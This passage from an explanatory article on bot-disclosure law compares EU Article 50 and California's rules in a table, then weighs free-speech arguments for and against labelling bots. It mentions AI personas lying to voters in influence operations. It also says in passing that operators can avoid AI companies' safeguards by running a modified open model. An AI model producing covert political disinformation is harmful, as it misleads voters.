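| An AI persona that lies to voters about a candidate | Covered | Covered |
| An AI persona that argues about electricity prices, with no vote or sale in view | Not covered | Covered |
| A bot that only likes posts, following fixed rules | Doubtful | Not covered |
| A troll who checks AI-written replies and sends them | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A troll who writes every word | Not covered | Not covered |

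The fourth case is a large gap, because people decide what to post in most known operations that use language models. However, the Commission says the duty still applies if human review is merely possible, unless a person properly reviews the reply and sends it.

Under Article 50, organisations must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This doesn't apply if somebody has reviewed the text and an identifiable publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, even if they post deepfakes on social media. Platforms that only host the material have no duty under the article, although the Commission encourages them to preserve any labels.

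EU disclosure rules cover foreign organisations that expect people in the EU to see their material, but the Russian operators behind a fake newspaper are unlikely to label their articles as required. The rules mainly affect businesses, honest users and the AI companies whose products an operator might use. An operator can avoid those companies' safeguards by running a modified open model.

### Do bots have free speech?

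Software has no right to free speech in American law, but the people who program or run it do, and the courts haven't settled how far that right protects a bot's output. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its output as protected speech. A bot that posts messages its owner wrote is an easier case, because the messages are plainly the owner's speech.

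Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made the best-known case against compulsory disclosure in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They accept that making a bot identify itself doesn't censor it outright, but one danger they see is in enforcement. If the authorities accuse an anonymous account of being an unlabelled bot, its owner may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise. Many of the accused would be people, given how often detectors are wrong. American courts have protected anonymous political speech, most famously in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which concerned unsigned leaflets about a school tax.

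Secondly, once every bot carries a label, a platform or a foreign government can block them all at once, including the ones that criticise it. Lamo and Calo also regard bots as a new medium for jokes, art and criticism, and some of these works depend on the audience not being sure whether it is talking to a bot. They support laws aimed at particular harms. California's law partly does this by applying only to certain purposes and intents, which is also why it covers so little.

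Defenders of disclosure reply that free speech exists partly for the benefit of listeners. A label leaves the bot's words in place and gives readers information they need to judge those words. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Meese v. Keene* (1987), when it allowed the government to classify certain foreign films as "political propaganda" and require disclosures about who was behind them. It has also upheld rules that make political advertisers say who paid for their ads.

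Labelling a bot "automated" is a good response when it poses as a neighbour, because readers would otherwise count a person who doesn't exist. The case for labelling is weaker when a bot posts earthquake warnings, and readers can't learn from the label whose opinion a message represents.

Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A councillor who received fifty comments from AI agents could then see whether they came from fifty residents or one company. But a dissident who used an agent to post in better English would lose the anonymity that made it safe to post.

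Labels might also make covert bots more convincing, because readers may assume that any account without a label belongs to a person. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened in California, where the law has been in force for more than seven years, and Europe's rules are only four months old.
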